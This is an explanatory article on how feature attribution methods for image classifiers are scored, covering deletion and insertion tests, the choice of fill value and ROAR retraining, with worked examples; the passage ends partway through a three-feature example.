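# How feature attributions are scored: retraining tests, object localisation, and why the metrics disagree

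## What a feature attribution is and why it is hard to check

A machine-learning model takes in a list of features (the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review, the columns of a loan application) and returns an output such as a price or a probability. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one particular output. Engineers use attributions to find out why a model made a mistake, and a doctor or a loan applicant may get one as the reason for a decision. Researchers developed most of the methods for neural networks, which have millions of weights that a person can learn almost nothing from by reading directly.

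There are dozens of feature attribution methods, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Deciding which methods to trust therefore requires a way to score them.

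### A model small enough to check by hand

Take an invented formula for the monthly rent of a flat, in euros:

$$\text{rent} = 200 + 12 \times \text{area} + 80 \times \text{balcony} - 30 \times \text{distance}$$

Area is in square metres, balcony is 1 if the flat has one and 0 if not, and distance is in kilometres from the centre. For a flat of 50 square metres with a balcony, 4 km out, the formula gives 760 euros. Suppose the average flat has 60 square metres and lies 5 km out, and half of all flats have a balcony. The formula gives 810 euros for that average flat. There are at least three reasonable answers to how much each feature contributed to the 760 euros.

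| Attribution | Area | Balcony | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 12 | 80 | −30 |
| Coefficient × value | 600 | 80 | −120 |
| Coefficient × (value − average) | −120 | 40 | 30 |

The coefficients show how much the rent would change with one more unit of each feature. Multiplying them by this flat's values splits up the 560 euros that its features add to the fixed 200. The bottom row splits up the 50 euros by which the flat is cheaper than the average one. Ranking the features by the size of these products instead of the coefficients moves area from last to first and the balcony from first to last. Area is the main reason the rent is above the fixed 200 euros, and also the main reason it is below the average rent.

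Researchers have taken each of these seriously. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model and measure each input's importance by the size of its weight. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that people who debug linear models usually look at coefficient times value. They then define an attribution relative to a reference input, called a baseline, and the bottom row uses this idea.

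An image classifier takes perhaps 150,000 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) and returns a score for each of, say, 1,000 classes. Each score is a highly nonlinear function of the pixels, so the classifier has no coefficients to read off as a linear model does. Close to a given image, however, the function is nearly linear, so Simonyan and colleagues approximate it there with a linear model. The weights of that model are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. An attribution map shows these weights as a picture, with brighter pixels for larger numbers.

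A map of this kind can suggest why a network made a mistake. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) show a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50, a standard network, also detects a cow. Their map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training data had few black sheep.

### The methods that the tests compare

Write $f(x)$ for the model's score on input $x$ and $a_i$ for the attribution of feature $i$. The gradient is the derivative just described, and gradient times input multiplies it by the feature's value, like the second row of the rent table:

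$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The multiplication has a drawback, which *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates with a black ball on a white background. If the image format stores black as 0, every pixel of the ball gets an attribution of 0, however much the classifier relied on it.

Both methods also fail where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit for an output that it produced alone. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies by the distance travelled:

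$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(z(t)\big) \, dt, \qquad z(t) = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $z(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$. In the example with $x' = 0$, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For images, the usual reference is an all-black picture. On the rent formula, Integrated Gradients returns the second row of the table if the reference is all zeros and the third row if the reference is the average flat.

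Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters how the gradient travels back through the network. Many networks consist largely of units that output $\max(0, z)$, called ReLUs. The ordinary gradient passes back through such a unit only if $z$ was positive. Guided backpropagation also blocks any signal that is itself negative. With $R$ for the signal arriving from above, each unit hands down

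$$R_{\text{down}} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } R > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The maps come out strikingly crisp. They are no longer gradients of the score, as Springenberg and colleagues note themselves.

The other family leaves the inside of the network alone and covers parts of the image. In occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced for image networks, a grey square slides across the picture, and the attribution of a patch $P$ is the drop in the score when the square covers it:

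$$a_P = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } P \text{ greyed out})$$

For a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the network predicts "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square covers the dog's face but not the ball, the prediction changes to "tennis ball".

RISE (short for randomised input sampling for explanation) covers many parts at once. It generates thousands of random masks $M$, each of which keeps some pixels and darkens the rest, and scores a pixel by the average output over the masks that kept it:

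$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1 \right]$$

Here $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Petsiuk and colleagues draw small, coarse masks and enlarge them, because masking pixels individually can change a network's output unpredictably and requires far more samples. The formula gives a pixel with no influence the average score of the masked images rather than zero, so only the differences between pixels are informative.

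The last three methods can wrap around any of the gradient-based ones. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a pixel's gradient swings sharply between images that look identical to a person. So they add random noise to the image many times, compute the attribution $g_i$ each time, and average. That is SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares, and VarGrad takes the variance:

$$\text{SmoothGrad: } \operatorname{mean}(g_i) \qquad \text{SmoothGrad-Squared: } \operatorname{mean}(g_i^2) \qquad \text{VarGrad: } \operatorname{mean}(g_i^2) - \operatorname{mean}(g_i)^2$$

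These variations look small, but they can reverse a ranking. Suppose one pixel has gradients of +3, −3, +3 and −3 over four noisy copies, and a second has a steady +1. SmoothGrad scores the first pixel 0 and the second 1, SmoothGrad-Squared scores them 9 and 1, and VarGrad scores them 9 and 0. On the rent formula, where the gradient never changes, VarGrad built on the gradient returns zero for all three features. This fits a theoretical result, cited in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), that VarGrad does not depend on the gradient itself and captures higher-order derivatives. That is a strange way to measure importance, yet VarGrad does very well on one of the best-known tests.

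A method's name also doesn't reliably identify its formula. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average, which would give the first pixel a 3 where the original formula gives 0. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that SmoothGrad's public code used SmoothGrad-Squared by default, although nobody had published that method.

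Two more methods appear often in papers on scoring attributions. The Shapley value averages what a feature contributes over all the orders in which features could be added. Class activation mapping combines a network's late internal layers into a coarse map of where the network detected a class.

### Why there is no answer key

Nobody can score these methods by comparing their output with the correct attributions, because the correct attributions are unknown. Hooker and colleagues explain that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it.

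The rent formula suggests that attributions can be hard to check even when the model is fully known, since nothing about that model is hidden and it still has three defensible attributions. Fixing the reference input does not settle the matter either. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit for the output of 1 to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the path. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, since the output stays at 0 unless both features change. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

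With real networks, we also don't know which pixels the network depends on. Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like static, with bright pixels scattered over the whole picture. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the network might really depend on those scattered pixels. They could not rule this out, so they looked at 200 random images and judged which method's maps were more visually coherent.

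Sundararajan and colleagues considered testing attributions empirically but decided against it. One of their maps, for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, marks pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. A faulty attribution method could produce that, and so could a sound method applied to a model that uses leaves to recognise butterflies. Removing the leaf to find out creates an unnatural picture, and the score may drop only because the network was not trained on pictures like it. Every empirical test they could think of mixed up these possibilities, so they turned to axioms, which are conditions such as completeness that any good method ought to meet. By their own account, the axioms do not single out one method. Methods that average over several paths, including the Shapley value, can satisfy the same axioms, yet integrated gradients and the Shapley value give different attributions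 for $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

### Faithful to the model, or convincing to a person

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates two properties that evaluations often mix together. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did. Judging maps by eye, as Smilkov and colleagues did, tests plausibility. The paper's example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then attaches similar ones to another model's decisions. The generated explanations read well, but nothing ties them to those decisions. The paper argues that where explanations have legal consequences, being plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination.

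An image classifier may use the background as well as the object it is meant to recognise. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier partly relies on the road, a faithful map highlights the road, but a test that compares the map with a human-drawn box around the car penalises it for doing so. A map can also look convincing while revealing little about the model. Sarpong and Commey report an experiment in which guided backpropagation produced much the same picture after the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones. A map that barely changes when the weights are randomised can't reveal much about the model, however crisp it looks.

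Inconsistent vocabulary makes this harder to follow. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the properties that papers claim for explanations and found that papers often use the same term for different properties and different terms for the same property. For example, what one paper calls robustness, another calls stability and a third calls fidelity.

### What the model uses and what the data contain

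Faithfulness does not settle what it means for a feature to matter, and this becomes clear when features are correlated. Suppose the rent data also include the number of rooms, which rises with area, but the formula gives rooms a coefficient of zero. Does the number of rooms matter?

If the number of rooms changes while area stays fixed, the predicted rent does not move, so on one view rooms get zero credit. But somebody told only the number of rooms could guess the area, and from it much of the rent, so on another view rooms deserve some. In the extreme case where rooms determine area exactly, a Shapley value computed the second way splits area's −120 euros into −60 for area and −60 for rooms, which the formula ignores. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither view is right in general. Of its two real cases, credit risk and biological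 discovery, one view worked better in the first and the other in the second.

Others do take sides. Sarpong and Commey cite one camp that says the second approach confuses association with causation and recommends the first in almost every case. The other camp replies that the first approach queries the model about inputs that never occur, such as a one-room flat of 150 square metres, where the output may mean very little.

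The tests differ in the same way. If we set the area of the 50-square-metre flat to zero and keep the formula, the predicted rent falls from 760 to 160 euros, so this model relies heavily on area. If we instead delete the area column from all the data and fit a new formula, it will use the number of rooms and may predict about as well as the old one, so area looks dispensable. The first experiment measures what a fixed model uses, though on an input (a flat of zero square metres) unlike any it was fitted to. The second, which is the idea of ROAR (Remove and Retrain), measures what information remains in the data, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model it evaluates is no longer the one that the attribution explained. In photographs, where neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other, the two experiments can give very different results.

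The tests in use fall into five kinds, each with its own idea of success.

| Kind of test | What the tester does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Takes features out of one input, highest attribution first, and reruns the same model | The output falls fast |
| Remove and retrain | Takes the top-ranked features out of all training and test data and trains a new model | The new model's accuracy falls further than after random removal |
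| Localise | Compares the attribution map with a box or outline that a person drew around the object | The highlighted area matches the object |
| Planted answer | Builds the data or the model so that known features drive the output | Those features come out on top |
| Ranking by subsets | Adds features from the highest rank down and records output or accuracy at each step | The curve climbs early, so the area under it is large |

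## Deletion and insertion tests: how the fill value changes the winner

A deletion test removes the features that an attribution ranks highest and measures how fast the model's output falls. It is one of the most common ways to compare attribution methods because it needs no human labels or retraining. But a neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so the tester must replace the removed pixels of an image with something else, such as black, grey or random noise. This fill value often decides which method scores best.

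### The two tests, step by step

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed a version for colour photographs. They divide the photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, overwrite the square with the highest attribution with random colours, run the network again, and go on to the next square. This order of removal is most relevant first (MoRF). The score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the output:

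$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original photograph, $x^{(k)}$ is the photograph after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all test images. A faithful attribution should produce a high score.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, about 16% of each image, with random colours and repeated every run ten times to average out the randomness. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time while keeping the total constant, won on all three. Gradient maps came last, and on one collection they did worse than a random ranking. Samek and colleagues suspect this was because the network had not been trained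 on images from that collection.

Petsiuk and colleagues, who invented RISE, run the test until nothing of the photograph is left:

1. Run the network on the photograph and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, and run the network again after each step.
3. Stop when the whole image is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under this curve. A small area is good.

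Their insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first, so a larger area under the curve is better. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion with ResNet-50. The next best method, LIME, scored 0.122 and 0.694. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image.

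Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred fill for insertion but not for deletion. Restoring an oval patch of pixels on a plain grey canvas creates sharp edges, which may lead the network to classify the patch as a balloon. A blurred canvas avoids these edges, and it gave every method a higher insertion score. Blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

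A tester can also remove the least relevant features first (LeRF), and a faithful attribution should then keep the output high for as long as possible. If both tests use the same fill, LeRF deletion duplicates insertion. *READ* (2026), which applies these tests to video models, points out that removing the lowest-ranked 70% of an image leaves exactly the same picture as inserting the top 30%. MoRF deletion is a different test because it removes the top-ranked features and keeps the lowest-ranked ones.

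### Two features are enough to change the winner

Suppose the model is $f = x_1 + x_2$ and the input is $x = (0.9, 0.6)$, which gives an output of 1.5. In the training data, $x_1$ averages 0.8 and $x_2$ averages 0.1. The table lists the output before any deletion, after one deletion and after two. The last column averages these three outputs, as a simple stand-in for the area under the curve.

| Fill value | Deleted first | Output | Average |
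|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $x_1$ | 1.5, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 |
| Zero | $x_2$ | 1.5, 0.9, 0 | 0.80 |
| Mean | $x_1$ | 1.5, 1.4, 0.9 | 1.27 |
| Mean | $x_2$ | 1.5, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.13 |

A lower output is better in the deletion test, so $x_1$ is the right first deletion with zero fill and $x_2$ is the right one with mean fill, even though the model and input are the same. In the insertion test, a higher output is better, and the winner changes in the same way. Starting from zeros, inserting $x_1$ first raises the output to 0.9, while inserting $x_2$ first raises it to 0.6. Starting from the means, the output begins at 0.9, and inserting $x_1$ first raises it to 1.0, while inserting $x_2$ first raises it to 1.4.

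Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, give the general rule. In an additive model, where each feature contributes separately to the output, the best order follows the change that each replacement causes. For a linear model with weights $w_j$ and fill values $r_j$, that change is

$$\Delta_j = w_j \, (x_j - r_j)$$

In the example, the changes are 0.9 and 0.6 with zero fill, and 0.1 and 0.5 with mean fill. Integrated Gradients returns these same values as attributions when its reference input equals the fill. A method can therefore gain an advantage just by using the test's fill value as its reference. The gradient is 1 for both features, so it cannot rank them.

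Hama and colleagues describe the fill in deletion and insertion tests as a policy that depends on the purpose of the study. Their example is an adversarial image, which differs from the photograph in only a few pixels but which the network assigns to another class. A deletion test that takes its fill from this image will show that the prediction depends on a few pixels. An insertion test that starts from a blurred image may show that it depends on many. They consider both results correct, each for its own starting point.

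### Fifteen methods under eleven fills

Real networks are far from additive, so it takes an experiment to find out how much the fill matters for them. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline* (a baseline is their word for a fill), scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They computed the scores again for each of 11 fills:

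- five plain colours: zero, a random colour, the mean and the median colour of the dataset, and the average colour of the image itself
- two kinds of noise, uniform and normal
- two shuffles, which swap pixels across the whole image or only within a neighbourhood
- two operations on the image's frequency components, one scrambling their strengths and the other their phases

The deletion ranking changed substantially from fill to fill, and Picard and colleagues conclude that deletion, as people currently use it, cannot reliably compare methods. The insertion ranking on ResNet-50 was much steadier. They then tested nine of the fills on a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Deletion was just as unreliable there, and insertion was less steady than on ResNet-50.

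In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) built 40 versions of the test by combining five fills, four patch sizes and two differently trained ResNet-50s. They used each version to rank six attribution methods and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet images. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when the most relevant patches were removed first, and 23 when the least relevant were removed first. The results below are for three of the methods under two of the fills. One fill pastes in content from a random training image, and the other uses a diffusion model (an image generator) to paint in something that suits the surroundings.

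| Place | Training image, MoRF | Training image, LeRF | Diffusion, MoRF | Diffusion, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Gradient | Gradient | LRP |
| 3 | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |

Integrated Gradients comes first in two columns and last in the other two. As Blücher and colleagues point out, anyone who wanted to promote a particular method could pick the version of the test that suits it. A method can also benefit from a favourable version without any bad faith, because most papers that introduce a method report only one version, and readers rarely learn how the method would have done on the others.

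### What the linear case proves

Picard and colleagues also trace the instability back to linear models. Write $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_d$ for the order in which the tester deletes the $d$ features. With zero fill, each deletion takes away that feature's weight times its value. An early deletion lowers the curve at every later step as well, so the sum of the outputs is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(i)}\big) = d\, f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d - j + 1)\, w_{u_j} x_{u_j}$$

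The sum is smallest when the largest products $w_j x_j$ come first. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, and occlusion with zeros all rank the features of a linear model by this product. RISE gives the same ranking because its score for each feature is half this product plus a constant shared by all features. These four methods are therefore optimal with zero fill, as the paper's first proposition correctly states.

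Their second proposition uses a fill that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the deleted feature. They conclude that the gradient (also called saliency) and SmoothGrad are now optimal because both rank features by weight alone. But the proof has a sign error. On average, the noise raises a feature by ½, so deleting a feature with a positive weight raises the output. Deleting the features with the smallest weights first therefore gives the lowest deletion score, and the gradient's order, which is the reverse, gives the worst possible score.

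Take $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at $x = (0.2, 0.9)$, where the output is 1.3. The gradient ranks $x_1$ first. If the noise raises each feature by ½ on average, adding it in that order gives average outputs of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.8. Starting with $x_2$ gives 1.3, 1.8 and 2.8, which is a lower curve and so a better score. The proposition does hold for noise that lowers each feature by ½ on average, where the gradient's order gives 1.3, 0.3 and −0.2 and the other order gives 1.3, 0.8 and −0.2. If the noise averages zero, the expected output stays at 1.3 and every order scores the same.

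The correction doesn't change the main point, which is that no method can be optimal under every fill, even on a linear model. With added noise, the best order depends only on the weights, while with zero fill it also depends on the values of the input. In the last example, zero fill would favour deleting $x_2$ first, because 0.9 is more than 2 × 0.2. The result doesn't transfer directly to the experiments, because their noise fills replace a pixel instead of adding to it. By the rule for $\Delta_j$, the expected change under uniform noise is then $w_j(x_j - ½)$. Neither the gradient nor gradient times input ranks features this way, but Integrated Gradients with a mid-grey reference would.

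### Why insertion looks more stable than it is

For a linear model, insertion depends on the fill value exactly as much as deletion does. This was not true of ResNet-50, and Picard and colleagues looked for the reason in the intermediate images that the network receives during the tests.

They measured how unfamiliar each intermediate image was to the network by taking the distance from the image's activations to those of the nearest training image. A large distance marks an out-of-distribution input. Deletion starts from a real photograph and accumulates 80% of its score in a few early steps, while most of the photograph is still there. Insertion starts from pure fill, and on average 80% of its score comes from out-of-distribution images.

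Picard and colleagues infer that insertion mostly measures how quickly an attribution gets the network back to familiar input. Methods that do this quickly under one fill tend to do it quickly under the others, which would explain the steady ranking. If that is right, the steady ranking is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a test can rank methods consistently while measuring the wrong thing.

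Others had been wary of insertion for similar reasons. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first few pixels largely determine both scores, and that in an insertion test these pixels sit on an image that is nearly all fill. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharp maps do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they bring in useful secondary detail early. This would help explain why RISE, whose masks are coarse and smooth, excels at insertion.

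Unfamiliar inputs can also distort deletion scores. In an experiment in the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Integrated Gradients made the output fall much faster at first than its two competitors did, but the curve then levelled off. A fast early fall earns a good deletion score, but the review links this one to adversarial examples, in which small changes mislead a network without removing much of what a person would use to recognise the object. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares attribution-based removal with random removal and separates two reasons why the output falls: the loss of the information in the deleted pixels and the unnatural look of isolated pixels. Blücher and colleagues found that a random ordering beat established attribution methods under the fills that disturbed the network most.

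### Removing information without confusing the network

A good fill would remove everything the network could use and still leave an image like those it was trained on. Samek and colleagues had already stated this ideal, and they tested four fills against it. When they blurred the squares or filled them with an average colour, the network tolerated the loss of more and more relevant regions. Random colours removed the information, whether they were drawn uniformly or matched to the statistics of real images. According to *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020), filling each segment with its own average colour hides even less than using a single colour for all segments, and the problem grows as the segments get smaller, because small segments are nearly uniform to begin with.

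Picard and colleagues measured information removal by how much the network's class scores drop as the fill covers more of the image, and familiarity by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the standard fills did well on both. The more information a fill removed, the further it pushed the image out of distribution. The researchers also gave a ResNet-50 images made only of fill, and for most fills the network confidently predicted some class, even though a grey or noisy rectangle looks empty to a person.

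Filling the deleted patches with plausible content from a generative model seems a natural solution. Blücher and colleagues favour it based on a score they call R-OMS (reference-out-of-model-scope), which is the average probability of the original class as random patches are removed. They treat a high value as a sign that the network can still process the image meaningfully. Diffusion fill scored highest. It also closely matched the results of leaving patches out of a vision transformer's input sequence altogether, which requires no fill. The choice of fill affected R-OMS more than anything else they varied, with a typical spread of 0.188, against 0.074 for the number of patches and 0.055 for the model.

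Picard and colleagues object with the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the attribution correctly marks the snow, the tester deletes it, and the diffusion model paints in new snow to match the rest of the scene. The prediction does not change, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. When the original class remains probable after a removal, Blücher and colleagues take it that the fill did not confuse the network, whereas Picard and colleagues argue that the fill may have failed to remove the information. A high R-OMS can mean either. The match with the vision transformer suggests that diffusion fill restores little of the removed information on average when the patches are random. It may still restore the information in the husky case, where the attribution selects the background specifically.

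The solution that Picard and colleagues propose is a fill made for one particular network. They search for an image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that hardly any information reaches the final layer, which computes the class scores. To keep the result similar to a natural image, they describe it as a sum of waves, fix the strengths $r$ of the waves at the dataset's average, and search only over the phases $\varphi$:

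$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\|^2$$

Here $h$ gives the activations of the second-to-last layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, the inverse Fourier transform, turns the waves back into an image. The image is the same for every photograph, so it can't introduce snow. It differs greatly between networks, and Picard and colleagues show nine examples. Results from Blücher and colleagues independently support making the fill depend on the network. Of the two ResNet-50s they tested, only the one trained with heavily altered images still recognised objects when a constant colour covered most of the picture.

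In Picard and colleagues' comparison, the new fill removes information more efficiently than the standard ones while staying closer to the training distribution. But they do not show how the attribution methods rank under it, or whether it makes deletion and insertion agree. The argument for it also concerns an image made entirely of fill, whereas almost every step of a test uses a mixture of fill and photograph, with edges where they meet.

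### Combining the two orders of removal

Blücher and colleagues also tried to make the choice of fill matter less. Let $R$ be the average height of the curve under random removal, which is the R-OMS score from above. A good attribution scores below $R$ when the most relevant features are removed first (MoRF) and above $R$ when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). Outputs lie between 0 and 1, so even a perfect attribution can beat random removal by at most $R$ under MoRF and $1 - R$ under LeRF. If a harsh fill puts $R$ at 0.1, the largest possible gain under MoRF is only 0.1, and small chance differences may decide the ranking. A mild fill causes the same problem under LeRF.

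Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) adds the two gains together, and $R$ cancels:

$$\text{SRG} = (R - \text{MoRF}) + (\text{LeRF} - R) = \text{LeRF} - \text{MoRF}$$

Here, MoRF and LeRF are the areas under the two curves. Samek and colleagues had defined the same quantity in an appendix, where few people noticed it. Using it across the 40 versions of the test reduced the number of different rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the table. For LRP, the variance of the score across the 40 versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two one-sided gains.

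SRG corrects for how strongly the fill affects the output overall, but not for a fill that changes some features more than others. In the two-feature example, this uneven effect still changes the winner. An attribution that ranks $x_1$ first gets an SRG of 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10 with zero fill and 1.13 − 1.27 = −0.13 with mean fill. The signs are reversed for an attribution that ranks $x_2$ first.

Picard and colleagues tested SRG with 12 attribution methods and 10 fills on 14,000 explanations, and found the rankings as unstable as those from deletion and insertion alone. They think Blücher and colleagues got more stable rankings by leaving out the fills that remove the most information. This may be part of the reason, although pasting in another training image also destroyed the prediction quickly. The number of methods probably matters too, since six methods and a random ordering are less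 likely to produce near-ties than 12 methods are.

A more favourable result comes from Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They computed insertion minus deletion for three methods on ConvNeXt, a recent image network, with three fills:

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

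The methods rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them change. RISE leads Integrated Gradients by 0.128 with noise and by only 0.038 with blur. Differences between methods in published comparisons are often smaller than 0.128. Changing the fill therefore seems unlikely to overturn a large lead, but it could overturn a lead of a few hundredths.

Ra-NEM, Møller and colleagues' own method, also had an advantage because it is a second network trained to produce attributions with high insertion scores and low deletion scores, using the same three fills. Training for the score is reasonable if one accepts it as the definition of faithfulness, but otherwise the result shows only that a network can learn to score well. Despite this training, Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG16, an older network, where RISE came first.

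Papers now commonly report insertion minus deletion as a main score. *Learn to Rank* (2026) calls it faithfulness, and *READ* computes it with two kinds of removal, filling regions with the average of the video clip and dropping them from the input sequence. Language models have a related problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removal tests may be unfair if some attribution methods lead to more information being removed than others, and adjusts the scores for the expected information loss.

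Some researchers no longer rely on removal tests alone. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) evaluate their variant of Integrated Gradients using removal, object localisation, a test designed to limit information leaks, and retraining, which adapts the model to the fill before its accuracy is measured.

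## ROAR: removing pixels and retraining the model

A deletion test can give a distorted score because the network is unfamiliar with the altered images. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR to avoid this problem by training a new network on images with the same pixels missing. The test became widely known partly because several of the most popular attribution methods did worse on it than choosing pixels at random.

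### Why retrain

The case for retraining rests on an experiment that involves no attribution method. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% on unaltered photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the original network failed because it had not been trained on such images.

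Hooker and colleagues conclude from this that a fill value is uninformative only to a network that has learned to treat it that way. Any other network processes grey pixels as part of the picture, and a few thousand of them scattered across a dog form an odd texture.

The experiment also shows how repetitive photographs are. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* reports a similar result for carefully chosen pixels. Classifiers lost little accuracy when trained on ImageNet images missing 90% of their pixels, or on images missing 95% from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. This repetition matters because a test that removes information can only work if the same information isn't also elsewhere in the image.

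### The procedure

1. Train a network on the original images. Use the attribution method to score every pixel of every image, in the training set and the test set.
2. Rank the pixels of each image separately, from highest to lowest.
3. Replace the top $t$% with the channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue value over the dataset. The experiments use $t$ = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.
4. Train a network with the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
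5. Train five such networks and average their accuracies.

The lower the retrained model's accuracy, the better the attribution method is supposed to be. The two controls rank pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that highlights edges. Neither depends on the network, so any method meant to explain the network should beat both.

### A check with sixteen features

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data, where they knew which features carried the label. Each data point has 16 features:

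$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a} z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The label depends only on $z$. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on $z$. A much larger disturbance $\eta$ enters all 16 features through $\mathbf{d}$, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ adds a little separate noise to each. All the random numbers come from a standard normal distribution, with $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ drawn once for the whole dataset.

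Hooker and colleagues fitted a least-squares model and removed features in three orders: informative features first, random, and informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when the informative features went last, although the first 12 features removed contained no information about $z$. With retraining, accuracy for that order stayed flat until 75% of the features had been removed, leaving only the four informative ones. They take this as evidence that ROAR identifies a terrible ranking that a test without retraining would have rated well.

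There is a catch, though, and a version with three features makes it visible:

$$x_1 = 2z + 10\eta, \qquad x_2 = z + 10\eta, \qquad x_3 = 10\eta$$

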